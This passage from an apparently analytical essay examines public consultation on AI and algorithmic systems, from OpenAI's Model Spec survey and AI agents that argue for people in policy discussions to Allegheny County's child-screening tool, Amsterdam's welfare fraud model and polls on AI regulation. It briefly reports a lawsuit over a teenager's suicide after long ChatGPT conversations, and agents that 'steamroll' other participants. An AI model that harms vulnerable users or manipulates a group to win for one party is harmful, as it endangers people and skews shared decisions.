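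The adopted change reached the published rules but altered little. The earlier text already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI added that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI distinguishes clarifying its principles from changing them, and this was a clarification. It may have made refusals more consistent, but it didn't require OpenAI to give up anything it had planned.

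The request for erotica wasn't new either. According to the October text, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, and the company was already exploring how to provide one. If OpenAI had granted the request immediately, it would have carried out its own plan somewhat sooner.

The disagreement over tailored political content was real, and OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. Participants judged one conversation at a time. Helping one person persuade her brother to vote may do no harm, but a campaign could use the same ability to send a million voters messages tailored to their individual fears. Those voters would be the people exposed to the risk, and participants weren't asked to consider them. This supports Himmelreich's warning that participation can create moral oversights of its own. It also shows why a survey of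 what people want from a chatbot is a poor way to find out what protection others need from its users.

OpenAI's other decisions make that refusal look less consistent. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Four months after dropping the test, the company cited the danger of mass political targeting as a reason not to follow its survey. OpenAI says that its limits on campaign uses give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. Both decisions could be right, since a ban on certain uses may work better than a laboratory test. But OpenAI surveyed the public only about the rule on what users could ask for, and announced the change to its own testing without a survey.

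The survey may also have influenced OpenAI's rules on suicide. One researcher inferred from it that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. Under the October rules, models should respond supportively when the context suggests a serious risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. The rules give the example of someone who has lost a job and asks where to buy rope. This change could be the survey's most important result, but it may have had little to do with the survey. The day before OpenAI published the findings, it was sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, so the company had strong reasons to change the rule whatever participants thought.

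### Less influence over the strictest rules

The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. A user can override a guideline about tone by asking the model to talk like a pirate. Nobody can override the top rules, which mostly forbid the model from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt the public's changes to higher-ranking rules.

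It makes sense for a company to be more careful with rules against helping to build weapons than with rules about tone, but the strictest rules are also the ones that protect bystanders. A user who dislikes her chatbot's tone can ask it to change, while someone whom another user might attack with the chatbot's help depends entirely on the company. OpenAI's approach therefore gives the public more influence over behavior that users can already change than over the rules that protect bystanders.

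To address the fear that a survey might weaken protections, a company could make it easier for the public to tighten the top rules than to loosen them. If participants wanted the model to refuse more requests that endanger other people, OpenAI could adopt the change unless it found a serious problem, but it could keep its present level of caution if they wanted fewer refusals. This wouldn't suit every rule, since refusing to give medical information can also be dangerous.

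### Discussion changes what a company can learn

Meta's community forums let participants talk to each other, which Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's survey gave them little chance to do. The company worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs "deliberative polls." Participants in these polls answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. The change in their answers shows how learning and discussion affected their views.

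An early forum brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In October 2023, another asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to act in human-like ways and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

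Meta's assistant began remembering personal details in early 2025, which is consistent with the forum's conclusions. This is weak evidence that the forum influenced Meta, because a more personal chatbot keeps people using it and Meta already had a strong commercial reason to build one. It doesn't show whether Meta would have listened if a majority had opposed the idea. The participants' condition that users should know would be a better test. To show that the forum mattered, Meta would need to identify a notice or setting it added, or a feature it held back, because of what participants said.

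### Letting an AI agent speak for you

Few people can spend a weekend discussing every new AI policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save that time, which Google DeepMind and a University of Chicago researcher have tested. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for her views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round of discussion.

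The researchers first let agents write rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of agents working together. They ran 1,000 of these discussions with simulated people. The agents produced some interesting ideas, including protections for AI agents that report other agents' misconduct, but they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. Real people argue about these topics for much longer. So the researchers switched to a task that forces disagreement, where the group divides a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, money spent on limiting government surveillance leaves less for giving people ownership of their data.

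In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction with each on a ten-point scale. On average, they gave 7.6 to joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent to represent them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process, in which direct participation scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single model and sending an agent scored 0.26 above it. By the same calculation, agents recovered 58% of the gap in participants' final comparison of the three processes and only 40% in the ratings they gave while each process was under way.

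In this study, "direct participation" meant joining a discussion with four AI agents rather than with other people, and some participants found it hard to keep up. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study. Anyone deciding whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly would need to test them against a real one.

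### Who gets the more persuasive agent

A separate experiment with simulated people examined influence in 5,947 discussions. The researchers measured how close the group's final budget came to each simulated person's preferred budget by adding up the differences across the four priorities, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half of their total is 20, so the similarity is 80.

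An agent moved the group closer to its own person's budget when that person told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other companies' models, and those on Mistral Large had less. A process like this could favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one. Confident and well-educated people already have an advantage in human meetings, but a system's designers can remove some of the new advantages by giving everyone the same model and limiting how much each agent may write.

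Four-fifths of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the system, and one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Participants whose agents argued more stubbornly for them tended to like the process more, so stubborn agents may please the people they represent while making the result less fair to everyone else.

Anthis and colleagues think agents could be useful where a decision depends on information that a company or government can't easily share. The idea is attractive for AI safety because an agent could read confidential tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and then argue for more safeguards, without telling anyone how the attacks work. But the person it represents couldn't check whether it had understood the tests or argued well. In the experiment, participants' agents ran on Google's Gemini model. If Google used the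 same arrangement to decide whether to release a new Gemini model, one Google product would speak for the public on the safety of another.

The study was a proof of concept, and Anthis and colleagues don't report that any company based a decision on the budgets. They recommend using agents to extend people's participation and warn against using them to replace it.

### What the companies kept for themselves

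These exercises mostly covered how a chatbot should talk and what it should refuse. Google DeepMind's study came closest to safety policy, but its budgets were hypothetical. None let the public decide how dangerous a model may be before the company must add safeguards, whether to release a particular model, or how fast to build the next one.

The way companies organise their rules helps explain this. OpenAI invites public feedback on the Model Spec but covers the most dangerous capabilities in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. The Model Spec acknowledges that changing a model's behaviour can't remove every risk. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-use Claude models and doesn't fully cover its specialised ones. Even a perfectly democratic constitution for a public chatbot would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

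Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't address public input into organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from work that does. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything and a new principle couldn't give it one. That reason was sound in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a real choice about safety. If a participant had proposed delaying the model's release, the moderators would probably have had to remove that as well.

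The companies also chose the starting points. Seven of the 21 statements that Anthropic's researchers used to start the voting came from the company's existing principles. Participants could add others, and the researchers doubt that the initial set made much difference. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the possible answers, so its participants could choose between responses but couldn't raise a subject that the company had left out. This format was much less open than Anthropic's but produced more precise answers. A company could combine the two by letting one group choose the subjects and another judge the examples.

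OpenAI argues that it should keep the final decision because its reviewers know about risks that don't appear in survey answers, such as a model misjudging what a user intends. It also argues that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in mind, so it needs contributions from many specialists. Any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. These are good reasons for specialists to draft the rules and check that they work, but less convincing reasons for the company alone to decide which trade-offs other people must accept.

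Commercial interests are also part of the decision. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success and that success as central to its mission. A company that profits from releasing a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether the public has given a good enough reason to wait, even if it is open about its interests and needs money to make its models safer.

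A company whose models affect billions of people can reasonably hesitate to be bound by a sample of 1,000. It could still ask the same people to check its final wording, and publish its reasons each time it refuses to follow them. It could also ask them about safety in terms they can judge, such as how many extra months they would wait for a more capable model if the time went into testing whether it could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

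Following the public's answer might put a company at a disadvantage. Using the public's rules lowered the score of Anthropic's experimental model on a test of general knowledge by only a tenth of a percentage point, but waiting six months for more testing could make a developer lose its lead. Companies have so far consulted people mainly on questions where an unwelcome answer would do the company little harm.

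## The case that consultation without power changes nothing

Critics of consultation would expect companies not to consult the public on the questions where the companies have the most to lose. They argue that when a decision-maker chooses the question and has the final word, consultation gives it legitimacy without giving the public any control. The decision-maker can carry out its original plan and truthfully say that it consulted people.

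### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US government programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. She defined participation as power, and ranked eight kinds of it by how much power residents had to determine the result.

| Rung | What residents get | Arnstein's label |
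|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share of decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A few seats, or a right to advise | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Leaflets and announcements | Tokenism |
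| 2. Therapy | Help with their own supposed failings | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that approves whatever officials propose | Non-participation |

Arnstein called consultation a sham unless officials combined it with other kinds of participation, whereas IAP2's scale treats it as legitimate where it suits the purpose. One of her reasons was that officials can get the answer they want by choosing the question. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a hostile crowd to vote for a health clinic by raising their hands, which one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers didn't know what else they could have had. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

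Arnstein also gave an example of consultation working. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid too much at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that these shops were often the only places nearby that would give them credit and cash their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This worked because the planners were willing to listen and the residents' explanation served a goal the planners already had.

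Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of these did so only after residents angrily demanded it. Philadelphia asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages without having consulted them on it. They threatened a protest and returned with their own terms for taking part, which the city copied into the application word for word. Residents got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and the right to hold up any plan until the city had negotiated with them. Arnstein was classifying how much power people had and didn't compare how the neighbourhoods fared afterwards. But the Philadelphia residents' ability to endanger a grant the city wanted clearly helped them.

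### Free work and borrowed legitimacy

Fifty years later, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) made a related argument about AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which warned of "participation-washing". They pointed out that people already take part in machine learning all the time, mostly as unpaid workers. For example, people label pictures for a company when they prove to a website that they aren't robots, and they improve models by using them, often without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent to this work and pay for it.

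They also think meaningful consultation conflicts with how the industry makes money. A workshop teaches a developer about one place and one group of people, but the developer profits by selling the same product everywhere without paying for a new workshop each time. Making workshops compulsory may not help, because where cities require them before granting a building permit, experts sometimes hold them and ignore what people say.

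Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, worry about what participation might replace. They give the example of British colonial officials in Africa, who ruled through local chiefs and so made their rule look like local participation. They conclude that, in AI, consultations run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". The conclusion is notable because six of the seven researchers worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind.

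Birhane and colleagues also count refusal as a form of participation. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They then refused to share the recordings with companies because they wanted Māori people to build the tools and benefit from them. Their refusal worked because the companies needed the recordings. Someone who applies for benefits has much less to withhold, since the government already holds her records and she needs the money.

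The format of a consultation can also determine which objections come up. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) observes that methods borrowed from product design give people few chances to question whether a system should exist. Citizens' assemblies avoid this, but they may dilute the concerns of the people a system affects most with the opinions of people who have less at stake. Young would start with the people a system is most likely to harm.

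### Objections that don't fit the form

In Pandey and Saxena (2026), *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the question is why consultations keep failing even when officials mean well. Pandey and Saxena call their answer the "legibility trap". The term comes from the political scientist James Scott, who described how governments simplify society into categories they can administer. The trap needs three conditions:

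1. An agency can account only for what it has written down.
2. It settles the categories for writing things down before anyone takes part, for instance in a contract or a reporting form.
3. The objections that would restrict it most don't fit those categories.

Suppose a city invites comments on a fraud detector and sorts them under accuracy, privacy and bias. One claimant says the model misreads irregular earnings, an accuracy problem that an engineer can fix. Another says the city shouldn't score poor people for fraud at all. Staff may file this objection under privacy or leave it out, and either way nobody has to answer it. Similarly, participants in OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec could rank four responses but couldn't say that the company should refuse to build the feature.

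Pandey and Saxena looked for this pattern in 22 documents about three American systems. They noted whose views each document included, what words it used for those views, and which known objections it left out. Two people did all the coding, settled their differences by discussion, and did not report how often they had agreed. Their method works well for finding gaps in a record, but it can't show what officials took seriously without writing it down.

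### Allegheny County scores families

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a judge is to remove a child from the home within two years. Staff use the score when deciding whether to investigate, and they can overrule it. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the data come from 21 sources, including the county jail and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The data would include less about a family that pays for its own therapy.

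In 2022, university researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants said that such tools spread surveillance, repeat existing racism, and use up money that the county should give to families. They also wanted families to have more say in decisions about the tools. The county had spent about $1.2m developing and evaluating its own tool. Another objection is that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* describes an audit by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the American Civil Liberties Union. The audit found that some of the predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and gave them no recourse.

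The official record of the consultation contains little of this. The county reports six meetings about the project, three of them open to the community, and says it invited more than 30 groups to the open ones. It says that feedback influenced the tool throughout but doesn't name any changes. Pandey and Saxena found that the "external stakeholders" the county consulted were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, along with the county's own staff. Families don't appear as participants in any of the documents. The record describes a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families. The presenters replied that it used only data the county already owned.

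A research review by Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists most of the strongest objections raised in the discussion groups, so Pandey and Saxena go too far when they say that these objections are missing from every official record. But the review came eight years after the tool's launch, took the objections from the university study, and says that the concerns "did not appear justified". The county treats them mainly as a problem of reassuring the public.

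The county has a reasonable answer on race. Before the tool, staff investigated Black families more often than white families with similar scores. One study found that the tool cut this gap from 10.6% to 1.8% among the highest-risk reports. Two of the tool's designers co-wrote that study, but a separate Stanford evaluation also found that the gap in investigations narrowed. Pandey and Saxena reply that staff deserve some of the credit, because another study found that following the score alone would have produced a 20% gap, which staff reduced to 9%. None of this evidence shows whether the county should score families at all, or whether $1.2m would have helped them more as cash.

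The tool has changed in one way that critics asked for. At first, it also predicted whether someone would report the family again. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Many problems with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2018), a critic objected that neither prediction was a prediction of child abuse. The county dropped the re-report prediction in its next version that year, and later explained that high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse. It credits formal evaluations with the improvements in that version, so the newspaper may have had no influence. The complaint was about what the tool measured, so its designers could address it without giving up the tool. The county still uses it, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

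The same county may be a counterexample. From 2017, it asked families, among others, about Hello Baby, a programme that uses data to find families with newborns who might need support. Allegheny County DHS's *Community Engagement* (2020) reports that their answers shaped how staff approach families and how much information the programme shares with the organisations that help them. The county also says it incorporated "all input", which is hard to believe when it consulted both funders and civil liberties groups. Pandey and Saxena say their theory would fail if a well-designed consultation made an agency accountable to a community without any legal power behind it. Hello Baby doesn't meet that condition, because the families could advise but couldn't enforce anything. But it suggests that people without power can influence how a system treats them.

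### Outvoted in Detroit, ignored in Oakland

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Civil rights groups had campaigned against it for years when the council voted on extending it in September 2020. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council approved the extension, and a councilman who voted for it said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool.

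Pandey and Saxena see this as an example of the trap, because the council treated a charge of racism as one preference to weigh against another. But although Petty lost the vote, her objection was on the record and reached elected officials, who were entitled to disagree with her. The better complaint is that the councilman's reason didn't answer what she had said.

The following year, Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city buys new surveillance technology. It also lets the police act without council approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves.

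Oakland, California, has stronger rules. Its Privacy Advisory Commission, set up in 2016, must review new surveillance technology before the city council can approve it. The council must also find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a partial escape from the trap and attribute this to four conditions: the law allows a binding refusal, the reviewers are independent of the police, the agency has to prove its case, and the city reviews the technology every year.

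Even in Oakland, the commission only makes recommendations, and only the council can issue a binding refusal. Arnstein would probably have put the commission on the placation rung. Its influence comes from a law that requires the police to wait for its advice and elected councillors to consider it. The arrangement also depends on the police obeying the law. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give the commission documents it asked for. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

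### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam listened to the people whose welfare applications its system would assess, but went ahead with the system against their wishes. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out applications that needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that using a model would let it investigate fewer people and find more errors. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined the project with the city's help, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

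City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member group of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and remove some that could introduce bias, such as age. But after three meetings, the council's members still opposed the project. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They called the model disproportionate because, they said, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

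Some arithmetic helps explain their objection. Of 1,000 applicants, about 30 would be committing fraud. If a model caught all 30 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other 970, investigators would still pursue about 49 people who had committed no fraud, more than the 30 who had. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so it expected more of its investigations to find something than in this example.

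The city continued, and in May 2022 it found that its first model was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality. It corrected this by giving some past cases in the training data more weight and others less. It then used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Who made the choice | Whom they were more likely to flag wrongly |
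|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (14% more likely than women) and people without Dutch nationality (30% more likely than Dutch nationals) |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (22% more likely than men) and Dutch nationals |

During the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at choosing whom to investigate. This was probably partly because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the score needed for an investigation could have reduced the number of people flagged, but it would not have fixed the new bias.

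City staff also had to decide what "fair" meant. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by that measure it was unfair to non-Dutch people. But of the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had done nothing to deserve investigation, so a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. When groups differ in how often they make errors, improving one measure of fairness can make another worse. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it was the kind of value judgment that Fiorino thought experts had no special authority to make.

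### Did the objectors stop Smart Check?

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but he acted only after the results came in. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that there would have been "parties who would have rightly criticized me". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model.

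The test results seem to have been decisive. The council's letter didn't stop the project, and de Koning said the team could continue after the earlier correction because the model had become fair. If the pilot had gone equally well, the city would probably have kept the model. But bad results don't always end a project, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says officials ended this one as political pressure grew. Dutch politicians had particular reason to be afraid, because the national government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the childcare benefits system, partly because of an algorithm.

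The objectors therefore probably changed the model's design directly, and they may have made the model harder for an alderman to defend once it failed. Their main demand, that the city not run the experiment at all, changed nothing when they made it. This only partly fits Pandey and Saxena's account. The city knew exactly what the council wanted and had it in writing, but could go ahead because nothing obliged it to stop.

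### What Article 27 asks of European agencies

Amsterdam had assessed Smart Check's effects on human rights, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists this among three impact assessments. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a similar assessment for many systems that the law classes as high-risk. The duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before using such a system, they must describe:

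- how, how often and for how long they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what harm it could do to them
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

They must then notify a regulator of the results, but Article 27 doesn't require them to ask the people on their list anything. A non-binding explanatory passage in the Act says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

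The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 required more. It added the assessment, which was missing from the European Commission's original 2021 proposal. It would have required organisations to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality and consumer protection agencies six weeks to respond. Smaller firms were exempt. The draft would also have barred organisations from using a system if they couldn't find a plan to reduce the risks. Negotiators left the duty to consult and the six-week period out of the final law.

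Parliament's draft wouldn't have changed much in Amsterdam, where the city consulted recipients for six months and then overruled them. It could have made more difference in a place like Allegheny County, because someone representing the families would have had to see the assessment before the tool went into use. Pandey and Saxena doubt that legal duties to consult are enough, since agencies would still record only the comments that fit their forms. A law could reduce that problem by requiring agencies to publish any request not to use the system, along with their answer.

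### A veto, a budget and an answer

The critics mainly want somebody outside the agency to be able to say no. Pandey and Saxena want the law to establish that power before any consultation begins, so that an agency can't decide afterwards how much weight to give the responses. They also want the agency to prove that a system is worth using, and to lose permission to use it if the system fails a yearly review. Birhane and colleagues think people should also be able to refuse to take part, as the Māori speakers did.

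Power is of little use to people who can't understand what an agency gives them to review. Philadelphia's residents could hire their own planners and community organisers, while Oakland's volunteers had no full-time staff. Pandey and Saxena therefore want public funding for independent reviewers. An AI developer's risk report would be even harder for volunteers to check.

Another demand is that agencies answer serious objections. Pandey and Saxena would treat the lack of a reply as a failure that the agency has to correct, even if its system works well. They think it does a separate harm, because people who speak for years without a reply stop believing that speaking is worthwhile. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". In *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Karine Gentelet (2024) also wants people to be able to challenge AI systems in court, and wants stronger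 public commissioners to audit them.

### What a veto could block

Denver's credit institutions and Smart Check's shorter list of variables show that advice can improve a plan even when the advisers have no power. Advice can also expose officials who ignore it. The Participation Council put its objection in writing, so nobody in Amsterdam can say that the project failed without warning. This is a reason to keep a public record even of consultations that an agency means to ignore.

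A veto can also preserve a process worse than the system it blocks. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that going back was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that recipients had always said the old process discriminated. A power to stop new systems would not have helped them with that discrimination, because the old process was already in place.

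It is also unclear who should hold the veto. Before Allegheny County had its tool, staff chose not to investigate one in four of the reports that the model would have ranked as most serious. Nine in ten of the children in those uninvestigated reports were reported again within two years. If the tool helps staff notice such children, parents who vetoed it might leave some of them in danger. The children are also exposed to the tool's risks, but they can't attend meetings about it. Nobody knows how much harm such a veto would do, because the county's review listed the tool's effect on child safety among the questions it still had to evaluate.

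Opponents of community control argued that it cost more, split up public services and let local opportunists exploit their neighbours. Arnstein took these arguments seriously, but answered that residents had already tried everything else.

A right to delay a system would avoid the worst of both outcomes. If the Participation Council had held one, it could have used its letter of March 2022 to halt work on Smart Check until the city published an answer and the elected councillors voted. Instead, the councillors learned about Smart Check a year later, in the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

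## Does the public want different safety measures from those chosen for it?

Amsterdam's Participation Council did not want the city to run Smart Check at all, so a veto would have changed the decision. A veto matters much less when its holders want what the decision-maker has already chosen. On Pettit's view, excluding them would still wrong them, because someone else would control the risks they face, but a developer that consulted them would build roughly the same safeguards. If exposed people want different safeguards, excluding them also changes how much danger they live with, which strengthens the case for giving them power.

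Surveys are the best evidence on what the general public wants, and they reach many people who would never go to a meeting. But unlike citizens' assemblies, they collect quick answers to questions that some respondents have never thought about.

### Choosing between packages of rules

Most polls ask about one idea at a time, so people can agree with all of them. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two packages with randomly chosen features. They may like one feature of a package and dislike another, so they have to decide which matters more. Because the features are random, researchers can work out how much each one matters by comparing how often people choose packages with it and without it.

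Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, 12,227 of them outside the United States. The participants came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

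- Their purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

A proposal's purpose had the largest effect on whether it was chosen. Across all seven countries, making safety the purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while government authorship and international scope each raised it by 2.9 points.

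| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |

*Effects in percentage points. Those in brackets could be due to chance.*

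These figures understate how often people put safety first, because in three of the seven pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. When the purposes differed, people picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The figure was about 69% in Britain, 65% in the United States and 51% in China. People in most of the countries clearly preferred safety, but they were far from unanimous.

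Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches to AI regulation are often out of step with what citizens want, and that the American approach of innovation, self-regulation and national rules is the most out of step. Their claim about the American approach is convincing on the goal of innovation but much weaker on self-regulation and national rules, since Americans only slightly preferred government to firms and didn't care whether the rules were international. Chinese participants preferred national rules. That is discouraging for Landemore and Tang's idea of a slowdown shared by the two countries, although people who prefer national rules in general might still accept a treaty on one particular danger.

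About 39% of participants failed a difficult test of whether they were reading the questions, but the results hardly changed when the researchers left them out. A bigger problem is that the experiment tested purposes, such as "people's safety", rather than specific measures, which could range from a warning label to a licence for every large model. None of the proposals concerned frontier models in particular, and none mentioned a price.

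### Do people who know more want less safety?

Companies have an incentive to treat public worry as a misunderstanding. In August, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI leaders had not done a good job of explaining the technology's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). He also called some public scepticism of rapid change healthy.

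The conjoint survey gives little support to the idea that better-informed people would worry less about AI. It included three factual questions, such as which of four companies develops AI. People who answered all three correctly preferred safety to innovation about as strongly as everyone else, and they were more likely to say that AI needs regulation. The questions were easy, though, so these results don't show what experts think.

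Social position made more of a difference. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The first group also leaned more towards government rules and away from self-regulation. Most executives and senior officials belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much other people care about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence than their main results.

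The most useful comparison between the public and actual experts is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on surveys of about 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI specialists in 2024. Among the specialists, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of specialists and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The surveys are old by the standards of AI, but they suggest that putting independent experts in charge of regulation might move it in the same direction as asking the public. Both groups may disagree more with the people who currently decide than with each other.

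### Too fast, and too little regulation

The best recent American poll on the pace of AI is by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its sample was 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, interviewed on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

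The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Its *AI Topline* reports that 65% chose "too little" and 8% "too much". Republicans were much more divided than Democrats, with 53% choosing "too little" compared with 77% of Democrats. Even among the 84 people who felt very positive about AI, 43% chose "too little" and only 4% "too much".

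A September poll of 1,502 registered voters found less alarm about the pace of AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of them said AI was moving too fast. Voters in both parties also agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. If the question used that wording, the answers show little more than that billionaires are unpopular. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry campaigned against, launched the new organisation that commissioned the poll.

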